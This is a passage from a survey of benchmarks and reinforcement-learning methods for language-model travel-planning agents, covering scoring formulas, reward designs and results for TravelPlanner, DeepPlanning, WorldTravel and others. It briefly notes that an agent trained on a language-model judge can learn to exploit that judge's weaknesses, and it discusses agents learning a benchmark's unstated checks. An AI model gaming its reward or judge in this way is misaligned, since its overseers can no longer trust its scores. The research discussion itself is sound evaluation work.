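The judges' approval of over-budget plans is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had instructed the judges to view slightly higher costs favourably if the plan offered premium experiences in return, so the approval partly reflects the researchers' own view that budgets should be flexible.

### One score, with weights from experts

Qu and colleagues combined strict and graded scoring in a single number. A plan first has to pass a gate, which checks its format and whether it makes sense: for example, the flights and attractions must come from the supplied data, and the traveller must not visit a museum when it is closed. A plan that fails the format checks scores −3, and one that fails only the commonsense checks scores 0. For a plan that passes both, the score is

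$$R = 2 + w_3 \times \text{quality} + w_4 \times \text{preferences}$$

The quality and preference scores are weighted averages between 0 and 1. For requests with preferences from a fixed list, $w_3$ is 1 and $w_4$ is 0.1, so a valid plan scores between 2 and 3.1.

Suppose a plan is perfect except that two of its ten attraction visits are to the same museum, on different days. Its score for avoiding repeats is

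$$1 - \frac{1}{10} - \frac{0.05}{10} = 0.895$$

This item has a weight of 0.2 out of a total of 2.8 for quality, so the repeat lowers the plan's score by

$$\frac{0.2}{2.8} \times 0.105 \approx 0.0075$$

The plan scores 3.09 instead of 3.10. In TravelPlanner, the repeated museum visit would make the whole plan fail. If the second visit fell outside opening hours, the plan would score 0 in TripScore too.

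To set the weights, the researchers had 203 professional travel planners compare 1,468 pairs of plans that had all passed the gate. Three planners judged each pair and could choose either plan or neither. The researchers then searched for the weights that best reproduced the majority's choices. Spacing out the day sensibly and grouping nearby attractions received the highest weights within quality, and famous landmarks received the lowest.

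The resulting score agreed with the majority on 60.29% of the pairs that had a clear winner (95% confidence interval from resampling, 53.4% to 66.7%). Guessing would be right about half the time. Two experts agreed with each other 71.69% of the time. Allowing for this disagreement, Qu and colleagues estimate that the score reaches 82.1% of the human ceiling, but guessing would reach about 66% by the same formula. A language model that simply compared the two plans did almost as well as the score, at 60.09%.

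The score is therefore a weak guide to which of two valid plans an expert would choose. It may be more useful for comparing systems over many plans, where errors on single pairs matter less. Qu and colleagues trained a small open model using the rule-based part of the score and tried it on their planning service. Users accepted 16.1% of its itineraries, compared with 7.35% for the commercial model it replaced. This is good evidence for the training as a whole, but not for how much the graded part contributed, because the training also taught the model to pass the gate.

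### A simulated trip and its budget

*TravelEval* has 22 measures in six groups: accuracy, compliance, time, space, economy and usefulness to the traveller. It calculates them by simulating the whole trip, including road distances and queues. The estimated queue at an attraction is a base time multiplied by one factor for the date and another for the time of day. The base time for a museum is 10 minutes. Late in the morning during Golden Week, a Chinese national holiday, the estimate is 10 × 10.06 × 0.9, or about 91 minutes. A plan that allows two hours for the museum would leave the traveller about half an hour inside.

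Such estimates expose problems that a list of constraints would miss, but they are based on little data. The base times are medians of two to six observations per type of attraction. The benchmark takes its target number of attractions per day from published travel diaries, which show what people did but not whether they would prefer a higher-scoring plan.

The clearest result is that every language model in the main experiments stayed within budget in fewer than 40% of its plans, which can be checked without judging quality. GPT-4o did best, at 38.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall, reached 31.1%. A rule-based program with no language model stayed within budget in 92.2% of cases, so most of the budgets were achievable. However, the program could drop the user's preferences when money ran short, and it matched the requested cuisine in 56.5% of plans, compared with 79.9% for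 Claude.

Runs with other prompting methods reached 47%. Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs, reached 57.0% on a sample of about 250 requests, but only 28% on the hard ones. Overspending was therefore common in *TravelEval*'s plans, however one measures the quality of a holiday.

### What belongs in the gate

Graded scores are most useful for finding out what went wrong. GPT-4o's final pass rate of 21.5% in TripTailor gives a developer little idea of what to fix. The separate results show that it almost never repeated a restaurant but kept to the user's meal prices in only 44.0% of its plans. Graded scores also help in training, because an agent that hardly ever produces a valid plan would learn little from a reward given only for valid plans.

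An average score lets success in one part of a plan make up for failure in another, so well-timed lunches can offset a missing flight home. For this reason, ChinaTravel, TripTailor and TripScore keep a strict test and compare quality only among plans that pass it.

The three benchmarks differ on what the strict test should include. All three require real places and workable transport, without which no trip can go ahead. TripTailor also fails a plan for one restaurant outside the price range, while TripScore treats even the user's budget as a preference and scores it by the hotels' star rating. Neither rule would suit both a traveller with $1,400 and no credit card, who needs the budget to be a strict limit, and one who might gladly pay $40 more for a better room.

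## Training agents on the constraints they are scored by, 2025

In 2025, several groups trained agents by using automated scores of the agents' plans as rewards. Models of modest size trained this way outscored GPT-5 on TravelPlanner, largely because they learned the rules that the benchmark doesn't state.

### Nearly every plan delivered, a fifth of them valid

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues gave existing models tools and ran them on the 1,000 test requests before training their own agent, Planner-R1. OpenAI makes the reasoning models o3 and GPT-5, and the Chinese company Alibaba makes the open Qwen3 models. The labels 8B and 32B give a model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

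| Model | Delivery rate | All commonsense constraints met | All hard constraints met | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.9% | 1.7% | 7.2% | 0.6% |
| o3 | 99.6% | 14.3% | 48.0% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.8% | 23.4% | 71.1% | 21.2% |

Qwen3-8B kept calling the calculator and the restaurant search until it reached the 30-turn limit. Qwen3-32B had the same final pass rate that GPT-4-Turbo had in early 2024, although it delivered fewer than half as many plans.

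Like GPT-5, o3 rarely failed to deliver: it left only four requests without a plan, while 883 of its plans were invalid.

### Turning the checks into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. Training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model doesn't need to see a correct plan, because it learns from the scores of its own plans.

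In training, Planner-R1 makes eight attempts at each request, each a complete run from the first search to the finished itinerary. What matters is how the reward for attempt $i$, written $r_i$, compares with the other seven:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

The choices the model made in attempt $i$ become more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that request.

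The researchers used only 180 training requests. TravelPlanner's training set has 45, so these were probably the 180 validation requests. Over 500 training steps of 16 requests each, the model made 64,000 scored attempts. *HiMAP-Travel* needed only the 45 official requests, partly because its system gets more training data from each one. The coordinator and each day's agent produce separate records, so four attempts at a seven-day trip give 32 records to learn from.

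Planner-R1's reward for a plan has the form

$$r = F \times (\lambda_1 c + \lambda_2 h + \lambda_3 C + \lambda_4 H + \lambda_5 P)$$

$F$ is 1 if the plan follows the required file format and 0 if it doesn't, so a badly formatted plan gets no reward. $c$ is the share of commonsense constraints that the plan satisfies, and $h$ is the share of hard constraints. $C$ is 1 only if the plan satisfies every commonsense constraint, and $H$ is 1 only if it satisfies every hard constraint. $P$ is 1 only if the plan passes every check.

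The weights $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_5$ determine which terms count. The dense reward uses all five terms, the category reward leaves out $c$ and $h$, and the sparse reward uses only $P$.

The invented Nashville plan satisfied seven of eight commonsense constraints and one of two hard ones. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) set every weight in use to 1 for a later agent. With those weights, the plan's dense reward is 7/8 + 1/2 = 1.375, out of a possible 5.

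| Version of the Nashville plan | Dense | Category | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| As delivered: stay too short, $40 over budget | 1.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay long enough, still over budget | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Within budget, stay still too short | 2.875 | 1 | 0 |
| Both faults corrected | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Both faults corrected, but in the wrong format | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If seven attempts produce the first version and one produces the second, the model can learn from the dense reward which attempt was better. The sparse reward gives all eight a score of zero.

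### What sparse rewards did to the smaller model

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues trained each model five times under each reward. The table gives average final pass rates on the test set after 500 steps, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Reward | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 39.9% ± 4.3 | 42.3% ± 8.0 |
| Category | 13.3% ± 23.2 | 44.1% ± 9.4 |
| Sparse | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 44.3% ± 14.1 |
| From dense to sparse in stages | 27.1% ± 12.6 | 47.0% ± 6.9 |

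The 8B model delivered no plans before training and still delivered none after 500 steps under the sparse reward. Presumably all its attempts scored zero, so it had nothing to learn from.

The 32B model started with a final pass rate of 0.6%. If its successes were spread evenly over the requests, a group of eight attempts would contain at least one valid plan about 4.7% of the time ($1 - 0.994^8$). With 16 requests per step, about three requests in every four steps would produce a valid plan, which was evidently enough for the model to learn.

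With the category reward, the 8B model's final pass rate varied so much between runs that the average means little. The delivery rate averaged 99.9% and hardly varied, so it would not have shown which runs had failed.

With longer training, the 8B model peaked at 56.4% and the 32B model at 56.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The higher figure is usually compared with GPT-5's 21.2%, but it is a peak, and the 32B model was unstable. In one run its pass rate fell from 44% to 26% and then rose to 51%. The averages after 500 steps are a more reliable measure of the training's effect, and they are still about twice GPT-5's score.

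### Stated and unstated requirements change places

GPT-5 and the trained 8B model failed for nearly opposite reasons. GPT-5 met all the stated requirements for 71.1% of requests and all the unstated rules for 23.4%. For the 8B model with the dense reward, the figures were 46.2% and 69.0%. Together with the delivery and final pass rates, these figures show how every request ended:

| Outcome | GPT-5 | Planner-R1, 8B |
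|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Plan failed on both kinds of constraint | 26.5% | 24.2% |
| Plan failed only on unstated rules | 49.9% | 6.3% |
| Plan failed only on stated requirements | 2.2% | 29.1% |
| Valid plan | 21.2% | 39.9% |

For half of all requests, GPT-5's plan met every requirement the travellers had stated but still failed. These plans were also complete and used only real places, because the scripts credit a plan with meeting the hard constraints only if it passes both of those checks. If the benchmark had checked only these three things, GPT-5 would have scored 71.1%, well above the 56.4% that the 32B model averaged with the dense reward. The objection that agents lose marks for undisclosed rules therefore matters much more for GPT-5 than it did for the models of 2024.

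Some of those rules matter more than others. In one plan shown by Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, GPT-5 chose the same restaurant on two dates, which many travellers wouldn't mind. In another, it didn't include a trip home. In a third, it booked one night at a lodging with a two-night minimum and routed the traveller through Traverse City more than once. The paper doesn't count how often each fault occurred, so the share of the 49.9% that a traveller could have used is unknown.

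The trained 8B model kept inventing entries and overspending, while every other type of failure fell below 10% after 800 steps. The trained 32B model invented less but struggled with cost and finding suitable accommodation. One request was for a five-day trip from Fayetteville to New York for eight people, with a budget of $6,900. GPT-5 left out meals and invented hotels, the 8B model exceeded the budget, and the 32B model produced a valid plan.

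The reversal probably occurred because the unstated rules never change, while each budget requires different choices. The same explanation likely applies to GPT-4o after its training on 45 human-written plans in 2024.

### Starting from successful runs

Wu and colleagues trained a 7B model, Qwen2.5, to a final pass rate of 62.8% on TravelPlanner, the best later result for a single trained agent. They first had the model imitate 1,198 successful runs by a much larger DeepSeek model. They then used reinforcement learning on 1,000 synthetic requests, after checking in the sandbox that each had a solution. The model's pass rate is still far below the solver method's 93.9%.

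The table shows their results for the 7B model on the test set. The last column is the average score on seven sets of factual questions, for which the agent could search Wikipedia.

| Training | All commonsense constraints met | All hard constraints met | Final pass rate | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 18.1% |
| Imitation only | 33.1% | 31.3% | 19.7% | 41.9% |
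| Then dense reward | 87.4% | 66.5% | 62.8% | 36.7% |
| Then category reward | 89.8% | 60.0% | 58.9% | 42.9% |
| Then sparse reward | 78.3% | 64.0% | 60.9% | 38.7% |

Sparse rewards worked here even for a 1.5B model, which reached 33.8% with the sparse reward and 33.1% with the dense one. After imitation training, the model already passed 6.9% of requests, so a valid plan would have appeared in many groups of eight attempts. Planner-R1's 8B model probably failed under the sparse reward because it started with a pass rate of zero, and its size alone does not explain the failure.

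Reinforcement learning again improved compliance with the unstated rules more than with the stated requirements, whichever reward the researchers used. The sparse reward gives no separate credit for either kind, so the choice of weights cannot fully explain the difference. Training on harder requests barely helped with the stated requirements. A 3B model trained only on hard requests met all of them for 47.2% of the test set, compared with 46.9% after training only on easy requests. Its score on the unstated rules was much lower after training on hard requests, at 48.4% compared with 79.7%.

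These scores are not strictly comparable with Planner-R1's. Wu and colleagues allowed their agents 60 tool calls instead of 30. They also told the agents in the prompt to observe minimum stays, include the return journey and plan three distinct meals a day, which comes close to the hints that the leaderboard rules forbid. But such hints are not enough by themselves to produce a high pass rate, since Kimi-K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters, passed only 11.8% of requests in the same evaluation.

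An agent can also improve without any score. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model propose alternatives to each action in an expert's run, carry them out and look at the results. The model then explained why the expert's action was better, and trained on those explanations along with the expert's runs. Llama 3.1 8B passed 32.2% of TravelPlanner requests after this training, compared with 17.2% after imitation alone. The study's agents chose from a fixed list of permitted actions, so these rates shouldn't be ranked with the others.

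### Planning, or the benchmark's rules?

Planner-R1's prompt doesn't mention repeated restaurants or minimum stays, but the agent's reward depends on them. Over tens of thousands of scored attempts, the agent had ample opportunity to learn what the scripts check, while GPT-5 had no such opportunity. Their final pass rates are therefore weak evidence of which is the better planner.

Training taught the agents more than the unwritten rules. The share of Qwen3-32B's delivered plans that met all the hard constraints rose from 17% before training to 57% after 500 steps with the dense reward. The agents also learned to search in a sensible order, for example by listing a state's cities before looking for flights and attractions.

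Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, tested where such gains come from by switching agents partway through a request. They took two of the 7B agents that Wu and colleagues released, one trained only by imitation and the other by both imitation and reinforcement learning. One agent worked on the request until just before its final response, and the other received the full record of searches and reasoning and had up to four more steps to finish the plan. The table gives final pass rates on the 180 validation requests.

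| Agent that gathered the information | Imitation agent finished | Reinforcement-trained agent finished |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent | 20.0% | 29.4% |
| Reinforcement-trained agent | 38.9% | 58.9% |

Changing only the agent that gathered the information raised the rate by 18.9 percentage points, twice as much as changing only the agent that filled in the final table. This suggests that reinforcement learning taught more than how to fill in the table by the rules. However, the record includes the first agent's reasoning, so that agent may already have chosen some of the hotels and restaurants. Among the 1.5B agents, by contrast, a better agent for the final table added 8.3 points, while a better agent for gathering information added only 1.7.

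If training teaches planning in general, it should also help on other tasks. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues tested Planner-R1 on *Natural Plan*, which has separate trip, meeting and calendar problems; *Multi-IF*, which tests following instructions over several turns; and τ-bench. After 2,000 training steps, the 32B model's score had risen from 11.3% to 19.5% on Natural Plan's trip problems and from 28.0% to 33.9% on τ-bench. The 8B model gained about one point on the trip problems, which is within the margin of error. After 3,000 steps, it scored slightly lower on both trip and calendar problems than it had before training.

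The researchers conclude that the agent improved on TravelPlanner without overfitting, or becoming too specialized in one benchmark. The results support this in that the agent mostly kept its other abilities. They offer less support for a general planning skill, at least in the 8B model, which went from no valid plans to about 40% on one travel test and barely changed on another.

Results on the factual questions also suggest some specialization. The dense reward gave Wu and colleagues' 7B agent its best score on TravelPlanner but lowered its score on the questions from 41.9% to 36.7%. With the category reward, the agent scored about four points lower on TravelPlanner but kept its ability to answer questions.

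### When a language model gives the reward

TravelPlanner can score 64,000 attempts automatically because its sandbox contains every price and booking rule needed to check them. A company whose customers can ask for anything has no such set of checks. In *DeepTravel*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge plans when training a planning agent for an app run by the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi.

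The researchers trained the agent in a sandbox of stored search results, which they refreshed every 24 hours. When they used live services instead, its tool calls succeeded less often and its reward did not clearly improve. Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they made tools fail at random during training. Failure rates of up to 5% had little effect on their 3B agent, but it did noticeably worse at 10%.

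DeepSeek-R1 acts as the judge, using criteria written by people. It first checks whether the itinerary is feasible and does what the user asked. If so, it checks whether the itinerary agrees with the result of every tool call. The reward is 1 if the itinerary passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

An agent can learn from such a sparse reward only if it sometimes succeeds. Ning and colleagues therefore first trained theirs to imitate about 1,100 successful runs. They also set aside any request on which every attempt failed, so that the agent could retry it after improving. Without these retries, the 8B agent's pass rate on hard requests with no personal constraints was 8.8% instead of 20.2%. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a related approach in the *AMAP Agentic Planning Technical Report*. They kept less than 1% of their raw data and saved the requests their model was least certain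 about for reinforcement learning.

On 1,000 synthetic requests, DeepTravel's 32B agent had final pass rates between 29.2% and 73.2%, depending on difficulty and on whether the user had personal constraints. It did better than DeepSeek-R1 in every group. But the judge that scored this test had also given the agent its rewards during training. Qu and colleagues did not use language-model scores in their own training because an agent can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

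Human ratings are better evidence. People passed 82% of the 32B agent's plans, 72% of DeepSeek-R1's and 38% of those by Qwen3-32B, the model the researchers started from. All the human pass rates are multiples of 2%, which fits a sample of 50 plans per system. The trained agent would then lead DeepSeek-R1 by only five plans and Qwen3-32B by 22. In a separate check of 200 plans, the judge agreed with people on 82%, and on 89% after the researchers corrected errors in the human labels.

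In other work, language-model judges have been much more lenient than programmed checks. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) reports results for another trained agent, based on Qwen3-14B, at three levels of difficulty. The agent delivered at least 97.4% of plans at each level, and a language model approved 74.3% to 81.1%, but only 5.0% to 7.3% met every constraint.

DeepTravel also has results from real users, which are rare in this field. The agent handled 6,224 requests in DiDi's app between June and August 2025, and Ning and colleagues report a final pass rate of 82.58%, based on human annotation. They don't give a delivery rate, but 98.04% of itineraries were complete.

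The final pass rate of 82.58% seems too high, because an itinerary must meet all seven criteria to pass and only 76.62% met the one for personal requirements. The two figures are compatible if at least a quarter of the requests contained no personal requirements, or if the figures come from different samples. On the separate criterion of factual accuracy, annotators found invented or mistaken details in about one itinerary in six.

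## Frontier models on tightly linked itineraries, 2026

Between January and May 2026, three teams published harder travel tests. Two require the agent to schedule a trip by time of day, so a long lunch can cause the traveller to miss a train. The third requires the agent to plan for a group of travellers over chat. Even the strongest models in the original experiments got most of their plans wrong, and some recent models often delivered no plan on the group test.

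### From days to minutes

TravelPlanner's day-by-day tables give no times for museums or meals, so the scripts cannot check whether a museum is open when the travellers arrive. An agent can make most choices one at a time, as long as it keeps track of the budget and avoids repeats. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DeepPlanning* that planning by the day is too coarse to test whether an agent can manage a whole trip. ChinaTravel already scheduled activities by time of day, but they consider its constraints too simple.

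DeepPlanning's sample itinerary, a two-day trip from Hefei to Nanjing for three people, has 28 timed entries. On the second day, the group waits for the Nanjing Museum to open at 9:00, stays until 12:30, has lunch, and walks along a pedestrian street until 16:00. They reach the station by taxi at 16:23, wait 55 minutes, and then have half an hour for security and boarding before the train leaves at 17:48.

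One opening time affects the rest of the day and possibly the budget. If the museum opened at 10:00 instead and everything after it moved an hour later, the party would reach the station at 17:23, five minutes into the time allowed for security. They could shorten the museum visit, but DeepPlanning also checks whether visits last a reasonable time. A later train might be full or cost more.

### How DeepPlanning builds and scores a task

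DeepPlanning comes from the Qwen team at Alibaba. It has 120 travel tasks, each in a Chinese and an English version, and a separate set of shopping tasks. Every travel task has its own sandbox with about 7,700 records on average, which the researchers collected from Chinese travel and map services. The agent has nine tools and may call them up to 400 times.

The researchers build each task backwards from the database. They pick a departure city, a destination and a date, then add the user's requirements, such as a flight after 7:00 or the highest-rated restaurant nearby. Next they add limits that the request does not mention, such as an attraction that is closed on the planned day or a flight with only two seats left for a party of four. Unlike a traveller's implicit needs, these limits appear in the search results, so an agent that looks carefully can find them.

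Finally, they adjust the database until exactly one optimal solution remains. A language model writes the request, and human experts check that it is clear and that the solution is reachable. Two schedules that differ by a minute can be equally good, so "one solution" presumably refers to choices such as the hotel and the train. The scoring does not compare the agent's plan with this solution.

As in TravelPlanner, another model (here Qwen-Plus) converts the agent's itinerary into a fixed structure, and code checks the result. The code runs 21 commonsense checks in eight groups, called dimensions. The dimensions include opening hours, the length of visits, and whether the agent added up the costs correctly. A plan gets credit for a dimension only if it passes every check in it.

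Let $d$ be the number of dimensions that a plan passes. Let $u$ be 1 if the plan meets all the user's requirements and 0 if it misses any. Then

$$\text{composite score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d}{8} + u\right)$$

Case accuracy is 1 if $d = 8$ and $u = 1$, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all runs, it equals the final pass rate. A plan whose only fault is a visit to a closed museum has a composite score of 93.75% and a case accuracy of 0. Missing one of the user's requirements lowers the composite score much more, to 50% at most.

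Each model attempts every task four times in each language, for a total of 960 runs per model. The table gives average scores with the date of publication. Unless otherwise noted, the models reasoned at length before answering.

| Model | Published | Commonsense | User's requirements | Composite | Case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 78.7% | 65.9% | 72.3% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 79.3% | 70.9% | 75.1% | 22.7% |
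| GPT-5.2 | January 2026 | 88.5% | 83.3% | 85.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | January 2026 | 54.3% | 29.9% | 42.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus, no reasoning | March 2026 | 83.6% | 79.9% | 81.6% | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 86.1% | 80.3% | 83.2% | 61.5% |

The March figures come from Qwen's *DeepPlanning* leaderboard, which the team updated on 3 March 2026. The update corrected some shopping tasks and left the earlier travel scores unchanged.

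GPT-5.2 led in January partly because it kept working longer on each task. It made about 224 tool calls per task and took nearly ten times as many turns as GPT-5.1, which sends many searches at once. Reasoning helped every model that Zhang and colleagues tested with and without it. But Qwen3.5-Plus, which joined the leaderboard in March, had a case accuracy of 25.0% with reasoning and 26.3% without.

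### A lower average and more correct plans

Claude Opus 4.6 has a composite score 2.6 percentage points lower than GPT-5.2's but a much higher case accuracy. About 590 of its plans were fully correct, compared with 336 of GPT-5.2's.

This can happen because a plan with one error fails, just as a plan with five does. In an invented example, two agents each write ten plans. Agent A makes small mistakes in six plans, of which four fail one commonsense dimension each and two fail two each. Agent B makes bigger mistakes in three plans, of which one fails four dimensions and the other two fail three each. For each agent, two of the faulty plans also miss something the user asked for.

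| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions failed, out of 80 | 8 | 10 |
| Plans that miss a user's requirement | 2 | 2 |
| Commonsense score | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Score for user's requirements | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Composite score | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| Fully correct plans | 4 | 7 |

Agent B makes more errors, but they fall in fewer plans.

The leaderboard scores show the same pattern. GPT-5.2's plans failed an average of 0.92 of the eight common-sense dimensions (8 × 0.115), and Claude Opus 4.6's failed 1.11 (8 × 0.139). GPT-5.2 had some fault in 65.0% of its plans but missed a user's requirement in only 16.7%, so at least 48.3% failed on common sense. Those plans failed at most 0.92 / 0.483 ≈ 1.9 dimensions on average. Only 38.5% of Claude Opus 4.6's plans had any fault, so those that failed on common sense failed at least 1.11 / 0.385 ≈ 2.9 dimensions on average.

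If failures on different dimensions were independent, at most 31% of GPT-5.2's plans and 24% of Claude Opus 4.6's would be fully correct. The actual rates were 35.0% for GPT-5.2, which is close to its limit, and 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is far above its limit.

Some of the errors that cluster in the same runs could come from missing plans, since a run that ends without a plan presumably fails all eight dimensions and the user's requirements. DeepPlanning does not report a delivery rate, but its commonsense scores imply that at most 11.5% of GPT-5.2's runs and 13.9% of Claude Opus 4.6's ended without a plan. If Claude Opus 4.6 had delivered nothing in 10% of its runs, those runs would account for 0.8 of the 1.11 dimensions it failed per run on average. The published scores are compatible with an agent that delivers a plan slightly less often but is right far more often when it does.

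The 2.6-point difference in composite score may also be mostly chance. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (October 2026), a paper on improving small agents, measured how much scores on DeepPlanning's travel tasks vary from run to run, and treats a difference of less than 3.5 percentage points between two four-run averages as noise. That threshold comes from small models on fewer tasks, so the leaderboard averages are probably steadier, but 2.6 points is still a small lead. The 26.5-point difference in case accuracy is well beyond this kind of noise.

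### Skipped searches, hidden limits and no final check

To find out why plans fail, Zhang and colleagues examined 80 failed travel runs by Claude Opus 4.5 and 60 from the shopping tasks. A run could contain several errors.

Some errors occurred because the agent didn't look up information it needed. To find out how long a taxi ride takes, the agent has to look up the coordinates of both places and then request the routes between them. It often skipped this, especially when the user wanted to see many attractions. In other runs, it found the right fact but then changed it, for example by listing a price of 100 yuan as 150.

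In 86 cases, a travel plan conflicted with common sense or with a limit the user had not stated, such as the number of seats left on a flight. Agents broke these limits more often than they broke the requirements in the request. An agent can check its plan against the request at any time, but it has to notice an unexpected limit in one of dozens of search results and remember it while planning.

In the largest group of failures, with 101 cases, the parts of the plan did not fit together. Activities overlapped, or one day did not follow from the day before. This group also includes plans with too many restaurants of the same type, which would not ruin a trip, so the count overstates how many schedules were impossible. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents lack a reliable way to check the whole plan and change earlier choices. Longer trips make this harder. Composite scores fell as trips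 grew from two days to seven.

*HyperMCTS*, a paper from September 2026, supports the diagnosis. It adds a form of tree search, in which the system explores several possible continuations before choosing one. Without the search, the open model Qwen3.6-27B had a composite score of 74.2% but a case accuracy of only 10.4%. With it, case accuracy rose to 33.8%, close to what the much stronger GPT-5.2 had achieved in January.

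The leaderboard's latest update was in March, so it has no scores for models released later in 2026. The highest case accuracy rose from 35.0% to 61.5% in about two months, and newer models may well have passed that.

### Appointments and closing times

*WorldTravel* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) focuses on timing. Its benchmark has 150 tasks, 30 each in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence, which average more than 15 constraints each. The paper lists about three per task for TravelPlanner, a count that evidently excludes TravelPlanner's commonsense rules.

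The constraints on timing are hard constraints in this benchmark, even when the user has not stated them. A visit has to start at an available slot, fit within opening hours and last long enough. Consecutive activities also have to satisfy

$$s_j \ge f_i + \tau_{ij} + \delta_j$$

where $f_i$ is the time activity $i$ finishes, $\tau_{ij}$ is the travel time to activity $j$, $\delta_j$ is the time needed for queues or security on arrival, and $s_j$ is the time activity $j$ starts.

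One of the Berlin tasks includes a museum that closes at 18:00 and has tours at 14:00, 16:00 and 17:00. The visit the user wants takes at least four hours, so only the 14:00 tour is possible. The museum is 15 minutes from the previous stop. If the travellers also need 15 minutes to get in, lunch has to end by 13:30, which limits where they can eat and how long they can spend on the morning's sightseeing. An agent that books the restaurant first may have to undo the booking. Wang and colleagues describe failures in which a model scheduled a morning visit when tours ran only in the afternoon, and allowed two hours where at least four were needed.

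The main result is the feasibility rate, the share of tasks for which the plan satisfies every timing constraint. The models ran in two settings. In one, the tools return written descriptions. In the other, they return screenshots of imitation booking sites, and the agent has to work out from the page which slots are sold out.

| Model | Written descriptions | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.67% | 19.33% |
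| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.33% | 14.00% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.67% | 2.67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.67% | 8.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.00% | 2.67% |

GPT-5.2's feasible plans fell from 49 to 29 when it had to read the screenshots, and GPT-5.1's fell from 25 to 4. How well a model plans from text is evidently a poor guide to how well it handles web pages.

Feasibility is a looser standard than a final pass. Wang and colleagues score prices and the choice of hotel separately, and only for feasible plans. GPT-5.2's feasible plans met 85.34% of these price and hotel constraints on average, so some of its 49 feasible plans had the wrong price or hotel. Its final pass rate would therefore be below 32.67%.

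Five people with graduate-level education also tried a sample of 30 tasks and had a feasibility rate of 77.86%, so the tasks are demanding but manageable. The comparison with GPT-5.2 is rough, because GPT-5.2 was scored on all 150 tasks and the sample may have been easier or harder than the rest.

The models still had difficulty arranging the times when they were given the scheduling information. For the 30 tasks with the most fixed appointments, the researchers gave them every opening time, slot, travel time and minimum visit length in a structured list. GPT-5.2 produced 11 feasible plans with the list and 11 without it. In a test on all 150 tasks, telling it to ignore prices and hotels raised the number of feasible plans only from 49 to 50.

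Plans failed more often as the number of timing constraints grew. The models' average feasibility rate was 36.3% for tasks with six or seven constraints, 18.3% with eight or nine, and 3.4% with ten or eleven. Wang and colleagues describe this as a planning limit of about ten constraints. If every constraint were equally hard and independent, the rate would still fall, but only to about 19% at ten or eleven. The steeper fall suggests that the constraints interfere with one another or that tasks with more constraints also have harder ones. The limit also varies by model, since GPT-5.2's rate was still 13.5% at ten or eleven constraints.

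### Runs that end without a plan

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in May, in *GroupTravelBench*, that delivery was not solved for all the leading models, although it had seemed to be by early 2026. In their benchmark, an agent plans a trip for two to six people in a group chat. Language models play the travellers, who reveal most of their preferences only when the agent asks. Each model attempts each of the 650 tasks three times.

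A run ends when the agent produces a plan in the required format. If the agent reaches the limit of 15 to 25 rounds, the system requires it to write a plan and allows three attempts. The system also stops a run if the agent makes an identical tool call three times in total or in two consecutive turns.

Qwen3.5-Plus produced no plan in 26.8% of its runs and Qwen3.6-Max in 13.0%, mainly because of repeated calls. The stopping rule is strict, and some of these runs might have recovered if they had been allowed to continue. But an agent that makes the same call in consecutive turns has usually learned nothing from the first result.

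The table compares delivery with plan validity, the share of runs whose plan passes nine checks on matters such as hotels, opening hours and transport. The last column divides validity by delivery, assuming that a missing plan counts as invalid.

| Model | Delivery rate | Valid plans | Valid among delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 73.2% | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 87.0% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
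| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 96.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.7% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model that delivered a plan least often had the most valid plans. Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-4B always delivered one, but they made fewer than four tool calls per task, compared with 24 for Qwen3.5-Plus. An agent that searches very little has little chance to get stuck searching, but it also has few facts to put in its plan.

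Cheng and colleagues attribute the loops to models not reasoning explicitly before they act. But in their own setup, the two Qwen models that looped most had reasoning switched on, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

The low validity scores may make the plans look worse than they were. By far the most common fault was a missing entry for local transport, such as a taxi from a museum to a restaurant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left out about 42,000 of these entries over 1,950 runs, or roughly 22 per run. Omitting them breaks the instructions, but travellers could often find a taxi themselves. Validity also does not cover the group's preferences, which the benchmark scores separately.

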